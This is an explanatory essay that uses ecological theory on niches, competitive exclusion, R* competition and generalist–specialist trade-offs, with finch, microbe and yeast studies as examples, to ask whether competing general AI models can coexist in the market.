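# Do general AI models face trade-offs that let different models coexist?

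## Niches, competition and the question about AI models

Several companies sell AI models that do many of the same tasks, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions. If one model were best at every task, what would keep the others in use? Ecologists have studied a similar question for about a century. Many species live on the same few kinds of food, and theory predicts that the better competitor will eliminate the worse one, so every case of similar species living side by side needs an explanation. The usual explanation is that no species is best at everything. Whether different AI models can coexist likewise depends largely on whether a gain at one task brings a loss at another.

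### Two finches on one island

Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of about a third of a square kilometre, has long been home to the medium ground finch, which weighs about 18 grams. In late 1982 five large ground finches, weighing about 30 grams each, founded a breeding population there. Grant and Grant (2006) reported the diets of both species in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*. In 1989 the medium finch's diet was 77 per cent small seeds and 16 per cent seeds of the plant *Tribulus*, which are large and hard-cased. The large finch's diet was 6 per cent small seeds and 82 per cent *Tribulus* seeds.

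A niche is the set of resources and conditions that allows a type of organism to persist. Ecologists use the term niche partitioning when competitors coexist because each relies mainly on different resources, as these finches do. The competitors may still share some resources. According to *Every inch a finch*, a commentary on earlier research on Daphne Major, the diets of the island's finches overlap quite broadly and vary with the seed crop.

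The finches also face a trade-off, meaning that being better at one thing makes a type worse at another. A medium finch with a big beak can open a *Tribulus* case but takes three times as long as a large finch, and the smallest medium finches never try. The large finch is stronger but needs twice as many seeds a day as a medium finch. When *Tribulus* ran short in the drought of 2003 and 2004, the large finches starved almost to extinction. Grant and Grant think that only the smallest medium finches could survive by eating tiny seeds, which yield little energy each, but they have no feeding observations to confirm this.

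After that drought, the medium finch evolved a smaller beak. In 1977, an equally dry year when only a few large finches visited the island, medium finches with big beaks had survived best because they could turn to *Tribulus*. In 2004 about 150 large finches lived there and had helped to strip the *Tribulus* supply, and the big-beaked medium finches died in greater numbers. The next generation's beaks were smaller by 0.70 standard deviations, the strongest evolutionary change in 33 years of study. Ecologists call it character displacement when competitors evolve away from each other in the traits they compete with. Two droughts on one island cannot rule out every other cause, and Grant and Grant wanted replicated experiments, but the reversal between the two years is hard to explain without the large finches.

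### Competitive exclusion

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist G. F. Gause studied competition under simpler conditions. He grew two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in test tubes on one food, a suspension of bacteria that he renewed every day. Each species thrived alone. When he put 20 individuals of each into the same tube, both multiplied for about eight days, until they were using all the food the tube could supply. After that, one species could grow only if the other declined, and *P. aurelia* gradually displaced *P. caudatum*. In further experiments, one species always died out.

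*P. caudatum* did survive alongside a different species, *P. bursaria*, because *P. caudatum* ate bacteria and *P. bursaria* ate yeast, according to Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*. Gause knew of similar cases in the wild. A colleague had watched four species of tern that nested together on a Black Sea island. One fished the open sea, one hunted locusts and lizards on land, and two fished near the shore in different depths of water.

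Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, stated the general rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed have the same niche and live in the same place, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will completely displace the other. Hardin thought that in practice no two populations multiply at exactly the same rate. Biologists often call the rule Gause's principle, although Gause credited the theory to the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra and never stated the rule clearly himself.

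Hardin's illustration is a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined holdings reach two million dollars, the bank takes back one million, from each in proportion to what he holds. Eventually the depositor with the higher rate has all the money. This happens however small the gap in rates, but a smaller gap makes it take much longer. With interest compounded yearly, the ratio between the two fortunes would take about 7,000 years to double, so a small advantage decides the outcome only if conditions stay the same for long enough.

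Hardin also conceded that observation alone cannot refute the principle. If two similar species persist together, an ecologist can keep looking until they find a difference, then call it the niche. It is just as easy to do this with AI models, since any two differ in price, speed or style. Such a difference helps to explain coexistence only if some users choose a model because of it.

### Breadth and level

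Hutchinson (1957), in *Concluding Remarks*, defined the niche precisely, as a region in a space with one axis for each environmental variable that matters to a species, such as temperature or the size of its food. This region, which Hutchinson called the fundamental niche, contains every combination of values at which the species could persist indefinitely. Competitors may exclude the species from part of the region, and the part that remains is its realised niche.

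A generalist is a type that uses many resources or does many tasks, and a specialist is a type that uses or does few. Both words describe a type's breadth (how many things it does), not its level (how well it does them). One ecological measure of level is R*, the lowest amount of a resource that can sustain a population. The distinction between breadth and level matters in Hutchinson's scheme when a specialist's niche lies wholly inside a generalist's. If the generalist competes better throughout the shared region, only the generalist survives. If the specialist competes better in part of it, both survive, the specialist there and the generalist elsewhere.

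A weaker competitor can also survive by tolerating a wider range of conditions. The freshwater shrimp *Gammarus pulex* reproduces two or three times as fast as its relative *G. deubeni* and appears to replace it where both can live, but *G. deubeni* tolerates more salt, so it has a refuge in brackish water. A type that was best at everything, which ecologists also call a superspecies or Hutchinsonian demon, would leave its competitors no refuge.

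### General and specialised models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm uses a large amount of text, images or other data to adjust the weights step by step, bringing the model's outputs closer to a target, such as the next word of a passage. In later stages, the algorithm typically reinforces correct answers and completed tasks. A training run for one of the most capable models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026).

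Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of data, such as court judgments, to make it better at one kind of work. It is a common way to turn a general model into a specialised one, and it usually costs far less than training a model from the beginning.

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Every answer uses computing power, or compute, so the cost continues as long as anyone uses the model. Developers commonly charge for inference by the token, which is a word or a piece of one.

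Scaling means increasing a model's size, training data and compute. Larger models trained on more data have generally done better at many tasks. If extra compute improves every ability, a trade-off that limits models at one size may no longer matter at a larger size.

A general model is one that its developer trained for a broad range of tasks, like the large language models (LLMs) behind the best-known chatbots. A specialised model serves a single domain, like a chess engine or a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Here "general" means broad, but people also use it to mean highly capable at everything. For example, three models might sell at the same price. Model A scores 70 out of 100 in translation, programming and law. Model B does only law and scores 90. Model C scores 95 in all three. A and C are equally broad, but only A leaves room for B. People dispute whether anything could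 be general in C's sense across all possible tasks.

### From species to models

The comparison between ecology and the market for AI models rests on the following correspondences.

| In ecology | Among AI models |
|---|---|
| Competing types: species or strains | Model versions, each with fixed weights |
| Resources: food, light, space | Tasks for which users will pay |
| Niche: resources and conditions on which a type maintains itself | Tasks and price levels at which users choose the model |
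| Persistence: births keep up with deaths | Revenue justifies the compute, and the developer keeps the model on sale |
| Change: selection over generations | The developer trains a successor |

The market does show something like displacement. Zhang and colleagues followed 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A leading version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, although its performance had not changed, because better alternatives had arrived. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and companies stopped offering a version after about sixteen months. A leading version's share of use halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. These differences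 are some evidence that tasks behave as separate resources. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, so displacement there is probably faster than among large companies whose systems depend on a particular model.

Gause's species began to displace each other only once they had taken up all the food in their tubes, and this market has not reached such a limit. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned, at the median, only 8 per cent less than before, despite having a far smaller share. While total revenue grows this fast, a weaker model can lose share to its rivals and still cover its costs.

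A model's niche has to include price, because users weigh quality against cost. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, found that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, mostly had high prices, while open models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly had low prices and high volume. It attributes this split to closed models capturing high-value tasks and open models capturing cheaper bulk work. An expensive model would therefore leave work for others even if it was best at every task. To exclude them all, it would have to be the best choice at every price.

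*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the spread of national AI programmes to character displacement, and predicts many models adapted to particular cultures and jurisdictions instead of one dominant global model. That prediction depends on a trade-off, which the ecological analogy cannot establish. Models will diverge if fitting one to a country's language and laws makes it worse for other countries. But if a single model can serve every country equally well, only government rules or preferences will keep the others in use.

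The analogy fails in two places, because people design models and can copy them at will. The medium finches of Daphne Major shifted 22 years after their competitor arrived, and selection could work only on the beaks that already existed. An AI developer can study a rival's strength and train for it in the next model, so competition may make models more alike as easily as it makes them different. A developer can also run as many copies of a finished model as its computers allow, without waiting for a population to grow, so a superior model could spread much faster than a superior species. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) suggests that limits on computing capacity may restrict how much of the market one provider can capture. In that case, weaker models would stay in use because computers were scarce, even if the models faced no trade-off.

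The other difference is that one developer can own several models. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competitors' models. A developer can withdraw a model that is still profitable or fund an unprofitable one from other income, whereas no species has an owner who does either. A developer can also occupy two niches by selling both a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one. Trade-offs could keep dozens of models in use even if one company owned them all.

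## Why niches cannot form when one type is best at everything

Competitors affect one another mainly by using up what they share. A type that is good with one resource and poor with another leaves enough of the second for a competitor to live on, while a type that is better with every resource does not. The argument has four premises:

1. The competitors need the same resources, and the supply is limited.
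2. For each resource, each type has an R*, the level at which its population just maintains itself. Below that level the population shrinks.
3. A population with enough of everything keeps growing until it has drawn at least one resource down to its own R*.
4. All the competitors have equal access to the supply, and conditions stay the same long enough for shrinking populations to disappear.

If one type has the lowest R* for every resource, it draws at least one resource below the level that any competitor needs. The competitors' populations then shrink until none are left.

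### The R* rule

When types compete for a single resource, the one that can persist at the lowest level of that resource excludes the others. This is the R* rule, where R* is the lowest level at which a type can persist. Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022), in *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, credit the rule to the ecologist David Tilman, who generalised earlier models of competition in the early 1980s. Suppose two algae compete for phosphate, one with an R* of 2 and the other with an R* of 5. The first keeps growing until only 2 units remain in the water, and the second starves. The second may grow faster when phosphate is plentiful, but it loses that advantage as the level falls.

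Two resources make coexistence possible. Suppose that three types of plant need both nitrogen and phosphorus, with these R* values:

| | Nitrogen | Phosphorus |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Type 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Type 3 | 1 | 2 |

Types 1 and 2 face a trade-off, since type 1 can live on less nitrogen and type 2 on less phosphorus. Both populations hold steady when the soil contains 5 units of nitrogen and 6 of phosphorus. At that point, phosphorus limits type 1 and nitrogen limits type 2. The balance is stable if each type consumes relatively more of the resource that limits it, because each then holds back its own growth more than its competitor's.

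Whether they reach this balance depends on the supply of each nutrient, meaning the level it would reach with no plants present. Suppose type 1 takes up two units of phosphorus for each unit of nitrogen, and type 2 takes up two units of nitrogen for each unit of phosphorus. If the supply of both nutrients is 15 units, the two types coexist. If the supply is 8 units of nitrogen and 20 of phosphorus, type 1 draws nitrogen down to 2 units and type 2 starves. If it is 20 units of nitrogen and 8 of phosphorus, type 2 draws phosphorus down to 3 units and type 1 starves.

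When type 3 arrives, it can grow wherever either of the others can, and it keeps growing until nitrogen falls to 1 or phosphorus falls to 2. Types 1 and 2 cannot survive at either of those levels, so they die out whatever the supply ratio.

Some resources can replace each other, unlike nitrogen and phosphorus. A finch can live on either of two kinds of seed, and an AI developer can earn its revenue from either legal work or translation. For such substitutes, R* is the amount of one resource that would sustain a type with none of the other. If the benefits of the two resources add up, type 3 still wins, because any mixture it leaves behind supplies at most half of what type 1 needs and at most two thirds of what type 2 needs.

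A newcomer may also be superior to only some of its competitors. A type with R* values of 1 and 4 would exclude type 1, but type 2 could survive because it needs less phosphorus. Tilman (2015), in *Biodiversity*, describes a newcomer that displaces two of the four species on an existing trade-off curve, which is the line joining their combinations of R* values. The newcomer's descendants then diversify along a better curve and displace the remaining two. The descendants coexist because they face trade-offs with one another. Something similar could happen if one AI developer found a much better training method and used it for a family of large and small models.

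Tilman calls a type that is best at everything a superspecies. In *Trade-offs in Community Ecology*, Kneitel and Chase (2004) called it a Hutchinsonian demon, after Hutchinson's puzzle of how so many competing species coexist. Such a type would need more than a low R* for every food. Tilman lists other trade-offs that can let competitors coexist: a weaker competitor may spread to empty sites sooner, resist predators better, do better at certain temperatures or gain more when resources fluctuate.

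Getting to a resource first can also matter. The R* rule assumes that all species have equal access, but a tall plant intercepts light before it reaches a short one. Qi and DeMalach (2019), in *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation*, worked out what happens when one species depletes a resource before its competitor reaches it. The two coexist only if the species that comes second has the lower R* and can live on what is left. If the species that came first also had the lower R*, it would leave too little for the other.

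Two people can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage. It does not apply to species competing for food, because they do not trade.

### How large an advantage can be

Most competitors overlap only partly in what they use, and one is usually somewhat stronger overall. In *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, Chesson measures both with a model that the ecologist Robert MacArthur devised for animals that eat several kinds of food. Niche overlap (ρ, or rho) ranges from 0, when two types share no food, to 1, when they use all foods in the same proportions. Average fitness (κ, or kappa) measures a type's overall competitive strength. It is the most food the type could harvest minus the food it needs for upkeep, all divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in the food supply.

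Suppose type 2 is common and type 1 is rare. Type 2 stops growing when its own numbers have reduced the food to what it needs for upkeep. Type 1 can increase from there only if type 2 restrains type 1 less than it restrains itself. In MacArthur's model the ratio of those two effects is ρ × κ2/κ1, so type 1 recovers from rarity if this number is below 1, which means that κ1/κ2 must be greater than ρ. Repeating the calculation with type 2 as the rare one shows that κ1/κ2 must be less than 1/ρ. Both types can recover from rarity, and so coexist stably, when

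ρ < κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ

The more two types overlap, the more evenly matched they must be:

| Niche overlap (ρ) | The stronger type's κ must be less than |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 times the weaker type's |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | no ratio allows stable coexistence |

With an overlap of 0.5, a threefold advantage therefore ends coexistence. The weaker type may still be better at harvesting one food, but that food does not support it well enough to make up for its losses elsewhere. So a trade-off can exist but be too small for the weaker type to survive. The shape of the trade-off and any difference in the types' budgets affect how large the gap between them becomes.

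Because κ takes upkeep into account, a type that harvests less of every food may persist if its upkeep is also lower. This is also a trade-off, much like the one between expensive and cheap AI models. If two types have the same upkeep, the one that harvests less of every food always loses. The better harvester keeps growing until the remaining food only just covers its own upkeep, which is too little for the worse harvester to survive on.

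A trade-off also needs the right environment to let different types coexist. Adler, Fajardo and colleagues (2013), in *Trait-based tests of coexistence mechanisms*, simulated thousands of plant species that differed only in seed size. Large seeds could survive where resources were scarce, but plants with large seeds produced fewer of them. At each step, about a tenth of the sites lost their plants. Each empty site then went to a species chosen at random from those able to live there, with better odds for species with more seeds. When every site had the same level of resources, only one species survived, despite the trade-off. When resource levels varied between sites, several species survived, and more variation supported more species.

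According to Tilman, theory now puts no simple limit on the number of competing species that can coexist on just two resources, as long as the supply of each resource varies from place to place and the species face a strict trade-off, so that any species better with one resource is worse with the other. Ecologists once expected that the number of coexisting species could not exceed the number of resources that limited them.

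### Evolving apart

Competing types can evolve to use different resources, a process called character displacement. This reduces their overlap and can let them coexist stably where one would otherwise have driven out the other. But the weaker type must be able to come to use some resource better than its competitor does, so a type that loses on every resource has nothing to shift towards.

*Character Displacement* (Brown and Wilson, 1956) named a pattern in which two related species may look much alike where each lives alone but differ clearly where their ranges overlap. On large Galápagos islands, for example, the medium and small ground finches have plainly different beak sizes, but on some smaller islands where only one of them lives, its beak is intermediate. A classic case was Daphne Major, which had almost no small ground finches and whose medium ground finches were unusually small.

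This kind of pattern has other possible explanations, such as that perhaps only species that already differed could settle in the same place. Grant and Grant had better evidence because they measured the medium finches of Daphne Major before, during and after the drought in which the birds' beaks changed. The large ground finch population had grown to about 354 by 2003. At the start of 2004, the remaining large finches together weighed about as much as the island's 235 medium finches.

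Food was very scarce. Grant and Grant watched at least 90 large finches search for *Tribulus* seeds for 200 to 300 seconds each, and none got seeds from more than two cases. In the 1970s, eight birds watched for the same length of time had each fed on 9 to 22 cases. By 2005 only 13 large finches and 83 medium finches remained, and the 68 dead birds the researchers found all had empty stomachs.

Among the medium finches, males that survived the 2004 drought had beaks about 1.02 standard deviations smaller than the male average before the drought, and surviving females had beaks 0.92 standard deviations smaller than the female average. In the 1977 drought, when few large finches were present, the survivors' beaks were larger than average, by 0.80 standard deviations in males and 0.74 in females. The generation after the 2004 drought had smaller beaks, and the decrease was within the range that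 Grant and Grant had calculated from the strength of selection and the heritability of beak size.

Genetic evidence also supports this. *A beak size locus in Darwin's finches facilitated character displacement* (2016) identifies a region of DNA, containing a gene called HMGA2, that varies with beak size. In the drought, medium finches with the large-beak version of this region had roughly 59 per cent lower fitness than those with the favoured version (a selection coefficient of 0.59). This confirms that selection acted on inherited differences, but the case that the large finches caused this selection still depends on the comparison with 1977.

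The medium finches could shift because large finches were not better at everything. If large finches had also been better at living on tiny seeds, a smaller beak would not have helped.

Few other cases are as well documented. Biologists commonly apply six criteria:

- The difference between the species exceeds what chance would produce.
- The trait affects which resources they use.
- Species that are more alike in the trait compete more strongly.
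- The places compared offer the same resources.
- The difference evolved where the species meet.
- The difference is genetic.

Stuart and Losos (2013), in *Ecological character displacement*, reviewed 144 cases and found only nine strong examples that ruled out other explanations. They concluded that the evidence for character displacement was weaker than its reputation suggested.

A case that fails the criteria may still be real. In *Moving Character Displacement beyond Characters Using Contemporary Coexistence Theory*, Germain, Williams and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual tests miss many cases because researchers must guess which traits matter. In one study of plants, only two of the 11 measured traits had diverged more where the species lived together, and a researcher who hadn't measured those two would have missed the divergence. Germain and colleagues propose measuring competition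 directly, by growing a few individuals of one species among many of a competitor. The experimenter would then check whether those few do better when the competitors come from a population that evolved alongside their own than when they come from one that did not.

Competition can also make species more alike. Weasel species that live together have evolved more similar teeth. Germain and colleagues explain that a weak competitor may gain more by copying the stronger one's use of a good resource than by becoming less like it. Copying increases their overlap but narrows the gap in fitness, which may make coexistence easier. A type that loses on every resource can survive only by narrowing that gap. If AI developers copy a rival's strengths, several similar models may likewise stay in use without separate niches.

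### Tilman's universal trade-off hypothesis

Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to produce a superspecies, and the fact that it hasn't needs an explanation. Tilman (2011), in *Diversification, Biotic Interchange, and the Universal Trade-Off Hypothesis*, suggested that trade-offs are unavoidable and that ecologically similar species worldwide face the same ones. If so, a species that evolved to be better at one thing would usually become worse at another.

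Tilman tested this idea against the fossil record of regions that were once isolated from each other. If species could get better at one thing without getting worse at another, millions of years of separate evolution should have given one region's species an advantage. Those species should then have displaced their counterparts when a land bridge or a change in sea currents brought them together. But fossils of molluscs, mammals, trees and other groups show that, with rare exceptions, similar species from the two regions coexisted for a million years or more after they met. A species with a large advantage would have excluded its counterpart much sooner. Tilman estimated from the length of coexistence that the trade-offs in different regions had differed by less than 0.1 per cent when the species met.

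The longer history of life also fits the hypothesis. More than 2,500 families of plants and animals have appeared since the Cambrian period, which began about 550 million years ago, and the arrival of new families and species seldom coincided with the loss of old ones. An analysis of 840 families of tetrapods (four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants) found only minor overlaps in habitat, diet, body size and region. Tilman interprets this to mean that new groups acquired traits that let them use neglected foods or habitats but made them unable to live as their ancestors had. Without this trade-off, he reasons, the new groups would have displaced their ancestors.

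This evidence is indirect because Tilman infers trade-offs from coexistence, using a theory in which coexistence requires trade-offs. The fossils therefore do not independently support that theory. Species on one continent may also have lasted because they lived in different places and seldom competed. Tilman acknowledged in 2015 that ecologists had seldom identified the factors that limit the species in an ecosystem, or shown that most of those species face the trade-offs the theory requires.

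His proposed causes are biological. An amino acid that goes into one protein cannot go into another, a cell that specialises in movement cannot also digest food, and all animals inherited the same basic cell chemistry. A computer program has no such inheritance, and its developers can replace its design altogether. So even if the hypothesis is true of living things, it gives no reason to expect that AI models all face the same trade-offs.

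### Coexistence without a trade-off

In a well-mixed setting, where every type can reach every resource, competitors need a trade-off to divide the resources stably. Some ecologists doubt that such trade-offs account for much of the diversity in nature. Simha and colleagues surveyed recent studies that tested whether pairs of species could coexist stably. On average, the studies concluded that only 41 per cent of pairs could, and the most common result was that no pairs could. Yet communities of many species are the norm. Simha and colleagues accept that species with identical requirements cannot coexist, but they think ecologists should treat coexistence as the normal state rather than a puzzle.

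Part of the mismatch may arise because researchers can measure only a few of the ways species differ and usually study two species at a time, although other species may change how those two interact. Simha and colleagues also trace the exclusion principle to economics. Darwin took the idea of a struggle for existence from the economist Thomas Malthus, Hardin justified the principle with the behaviour of competitors in a market, and R* theory borrowed from microeconomics. The resemblance between ecological theory and the market for AI models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if ecologists had developed the theory independently of economics.

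*A universal coexistence hypothesis resolves the biodiversity paradox* points out that forests hold many species and that species without specialised trade-offs repeatedly invade them. This is hard to explain with any theory that requires strict trade-offs. The paper proposes that species respond differently to their surroundings in so many ways that individuals naturally compete most with members of their own species. If so, coexistence may not require a precise trade-off between abilities. But the species still have to differ, and the proposal gives no reason to think that a species could survive a competitor that did better under all conditions.

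Neutral theory assumes that an individual's prospects do not depend on its species, so every species has the same κ and ρ is 1 for every pair. Chesson's condition then fails, because it requires the fitness ratio to lie strictly between ρ and 1/ρ, and all three equal 1. A species that becomes rare therefore has no tendency to recover. Population sizes drift by chance until one species after another dies out, and only the arrival or evolution of new species maintains diversity. Neutral models have reproduced how many species are common and how many are rare in some very diverse communities, but many of their other predictions have failed.

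Neutral theory shows that species can coexist for a long time without trade-offs, but only if no species is better than the rest. AI models that were equally good at everything could share a market in the same way, with users choosing among them more or less at random.

Random fluctuations in growth rates can speed up the losses. *Fluctuating growth rates link turnover and unevenness in species-rich communities* (2025) analyses species whose growth rates fluctuate but have the same long-run average. A species that has become rare needs an exceptionally good period to recover, because its gains are proportional to its small numbers. Eventually a few species dominate, though this takes a long time if the fluctuations are small or conditions change quickly relative to the length of a generation.

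A refuge can protect even a type that is worse at everything. *Spatial structure promotes coexistence, resilience, and synergy in microbial communities* (2026) models microbes that feed partly from a shared pool of nutrients and partly from their own surroundings. Two species cannot stably coexist in the well-mixed version, but both can persist when each feeds only from its own surroundings. In larger communities, partial separation can be enough. Slow diffusion of nutrients helps protect weaker competitors, because a stronger species cannot use up food that does not reach it. The protection lasts only while the stronger species stays out of the weaker one's surroundings. Government rules that favour a domestic AI model would protect that model in the same way.

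The last exception is temporary. When one type has only a small advantage, as in Hardin's bank, it takes a long time to displace the other. If two types start with equal numbers and one multiplies 1 per cent faster per generation, the other's share takes about 460 generations to fall to 1 per cent. With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes about 48. Technion's *Theoretical community ecology* argues that, because disturbances constantly interrupt competition, asking how long two species will coexist is often more useful than asking whether they will coexist for ever. It finds that similar competitive strength often prolongs coexistence more than differences in resource use do.

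AI companies release new models so often that a slightly inferior model may have a successor before better models drive it out of the market. Several companies could then stay in the market without lasting niches if they took turns having the best model. But if one company's models were the best at everything in every generation, its rivals would keep losing market share.

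## Whether a jack of all trades is master of none in nature

Applied to living things, the saying "jack of all trades, master of none" means that a generalist does worse on each resource than the specialist on that resource. This is a stronger claim than that trade-offs exist. Suppose a bird scores 6 out of 10 at eating each of seeds, insects and fruit. The principle holds only if there is a seed specialist, an insect specialist and a fruit specialist that each score more than 6 on their own food. The generalist may still have the best average of the four birds, and it may outlast the specialists if the food supply keeps changing.

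If a jack of all trades were always master of none, no generalist could be a superspecies, meaning a species that is best at everything. But species can coexist even if the principle sometimes fails. If one bird were better than every competitor at eating both seeds and insects, it would break the principle, but another species could still live on fruit. Evidence against the principle is therefore not enough to show that a superspecies is possible.

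The ecologist Richard Levins, an early theorist of evolution in varied environments, asked why every species is not a generalist. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) explains that all natural environments vary, and that a species that can use more resources should have an advantage over one that uses fewer. Since specialists persist, adapting to several environments must have some drawback. Levins assumed this drawback in his models without specifying its cause. When biologists later tried to measure it, they found trade-offs in some organisms but not in others. In some viruses, better performance on one host goes with worse performance on another, in some it goes with better performance, and in others the two are unrelated.

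### Why breadth might have a cost

Oikos' *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (2011), a blog post by the ecologist Jeremy Fox, lists four standard reasons to expect trade-offs:

- Allocation: energy, material or time that an organism spends on one thing, such as a defensive structure, is not available for another, such as reproduction.
- Antagonistic pleiotropy: a gene that helps in one setting does harm in another.
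- Decay of unused abilities: a mutation that damages the eyes of a cave fish does it no harm in the dark, so such mutations build up.
- Physical limits: a system that works fast tends to work less efficiently, which is why powerful car engines burn more fuel.

These reasons differ in whether they prevent one type from having both abilities. When they do, the result is called a constraint trade-off. Physical limits produce one directly. Allocation produces one only while the total is fixed, since an organism that obtains more energy can put more into everything. Pleiotropy produces one only if no other mutation brings the benefit without the harm. Decay can produce a trade-off even when one type could have both abilities. A cave fish with working eyes is possible, but in the dark it has no advantage over a blind one. Fox still counts decay as a constraint, because organisms cannot maintain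 an unused ability over evolutionary time.

Visher and Boots describe an attempt to tell pleiotropy from decay in bacteria that had evolved on one new food source for 20,000 generations. If decay had caused the bacteria to lose other abilities, the losses should have built up gradually and been larger in lineages with high mutation rates. Instead, the bacteria lost much of their ability to use other foods soon after they adapted to the new one, and the lineages with high mutation rates lost no more than the rest. Both findings suggest pleiotropy. But when other researchers tested the same lineages on a broader range of nutrients after 50,000 generations, those with high mutation rates had lost more, so decay may take longer to show.

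Generalists can also fall behind because they adapt more slowly. If each generation of a parasite lives in only one kind of host, natural selection acts only on how well it does in that host. In that generation, selection neither spreads mutations that would help in other hosts nor removes those that would be harmful there. So even a generalist that could in principle match every specialist would keep falling behind. A larger population partly makes up for this by producing more useful mutations, but each one takes longer to spread. The delay matters most when the environment keeps changing, as it does for a parasite whose hosts evolve new defences.

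A biologist who measures a generalist only once can't tell a permanent limit from a delay. With enough time in a stable environment, the generalist can overcome a delay but not a limit.

### Three evolution experiments

Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, let a single-celled parasite evolve in four lines of yellow fever mosquito, each descended from a single female. Some parasite populations spent 13 generations in one line, some lived in a mixture of all four, and some moved from one line to the next each generation. Legros and Koella then exposed larvae from every line to every parasite population and counted how many became infected.

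| Parasites | Larvae infected |
|---|---|
| Specialists, on their own mosquito line | 73.7 per cent |
| Generalists that evolved in a mixture of lines | 63.4 per cent |
| Generalists that evolved in alternating lines | 63.6 per cent |
| Specialists, on the other lines | 53.5 per cent |

The infection rates fit the principle well. Generalists' rates were about ten percentage points lower than specialists' on the specialists' own hosts, and about ten points higher on unfamiliar hosts. Averaged over all four lines, generalists infected 63.5 per cent of larvae and specialists 58.5 per cent, although chance could explain that difference. The trade-off affected only infection, since all the parasites produced similar numbers of spores once inside a mosquito.

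The cause of the gap is uncertain. A parasite that alternated between lines had spent only three or four generations in each, while a specialist had spent all 13 in one. Legros and Koella acknowledge that a longer experiment might have closed the gap. They also had no ancestral parasites for comparison, because the spores do not survive long in storage, so they could not tell whether the specialists had improved on their own hosts, become worse on the others, or both.

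Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, ran a longer experiment with the wheat curl mite, a crop pest. They kept ten populations on wheat and ten on barley, and switched another ten between the two crops every three generations. All the populations descended from mites collected on wheat. After 45 generations, the switching mites did as well on barley as the barley specialists. By 60 generations they had fallen behind, with about 24 per cent fewer mites after two weeks of growth. On wheat they were behind the wheat specialists at both points, by about 46 and then 42 per cent.

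Slower adaptation could explain the results on barley. The switching mites had spent only half their generations there, and Skoracka and colleagues think the gap opened because the barley specialists kept improving. Wheat specialists did worse on barley than the switching mites did, but barley specialists did just as well on wheat as the switching mites. Adapting to both grains also brought a benefit that the principle does not cover. The switching mites multiplied faster than either kind of specialist on rye and smooth brome, two grasses that were not part of the evolution experiment.

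The third experiment had enough replicates to reveal rare outcomes. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach...* (Fasanello, Liu and colleagues, 2023) followed 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations. Some lineages lived in constant conditions, with or without a harmful amount of salt or copper, while for others the concentration changed every day. The researchers measured how much each lineage had improved in plain food and under high stress, then drew a straight line between the average results of specialists from plain food and specialists from constant high stress. A lineage from changing conditions showed a disadvantage from being a generalist if it fell below this line.

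| Lineages from changing conditions | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line (a cost) | 58 | 46 |
| Not measurably different from the line | 30 | 34 |
| Above the line | 17 | 8 |

More than half of the lineages fell short of the line, and about a third had no shortfall that the experiment could detect. But a lineage can reach the line and still fit the jack-of-all-trades principle, since one halfway along it does worse than the plain-food specialists in plain food and worse than the stress specialists under stress. Fasanello and colleagues found a few lineages that could outcompete specialists in the specialists' own environments, and these are the clearest exceptions to the principle.

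The copper lineages also show that a generalist's disadvantage need not come from pleiotropy. Yeast that evolved under constant high copper did no worse in plain food than its ancestors, and yeast that evolved in plain food often became better at tolerating copper. Adapting to one condition therefore did not generally harm performance in the other, but about half the lineages that evolved under changing copper levels had a disadvantage. Fasanello and colleagues think these lineages probably evolved more slowly and had not finished adapting.

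More time would help such lineages catch up, but it can also lead to trade-offs that were absent at first. Visher and Boots describe bacteria that initially adapted to several foods as fast as specialists adapted to one, then lagged behind. A population far from its limits can improve at everything because many available mutations help in one environment without doing harm in another. Those mutations run out as the population nears its limits. Fasanello and colleagues cite a review of 40 studies in which trade-offs were more often absent after short periods of adaptation.

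### A thousand species of yeast

Comparing existing species avoids the problem of short experiments. In *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts*, Opulente, LaBella and colleagues (2024) studied a group of yeasts that has been evolving for more than 400 million years. They analysed the genomes of 1,154 strains from 1,051 species, nearly all the known species in the group, and measured how fast 853 strains grew on 18 sources of carbon, such as sugars. Yeasts that could use many carbon sources grew faster than those that could use few, and could also use more nitrogen sources.

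"The generalists are better across all the carbon sources they can use," said Chris Todd Hittinger, a geneticist who helped lead the research, in the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *These Jacks-of-all-trades are masters, too*. He had expected specialists to be better at the foods they specialised in.

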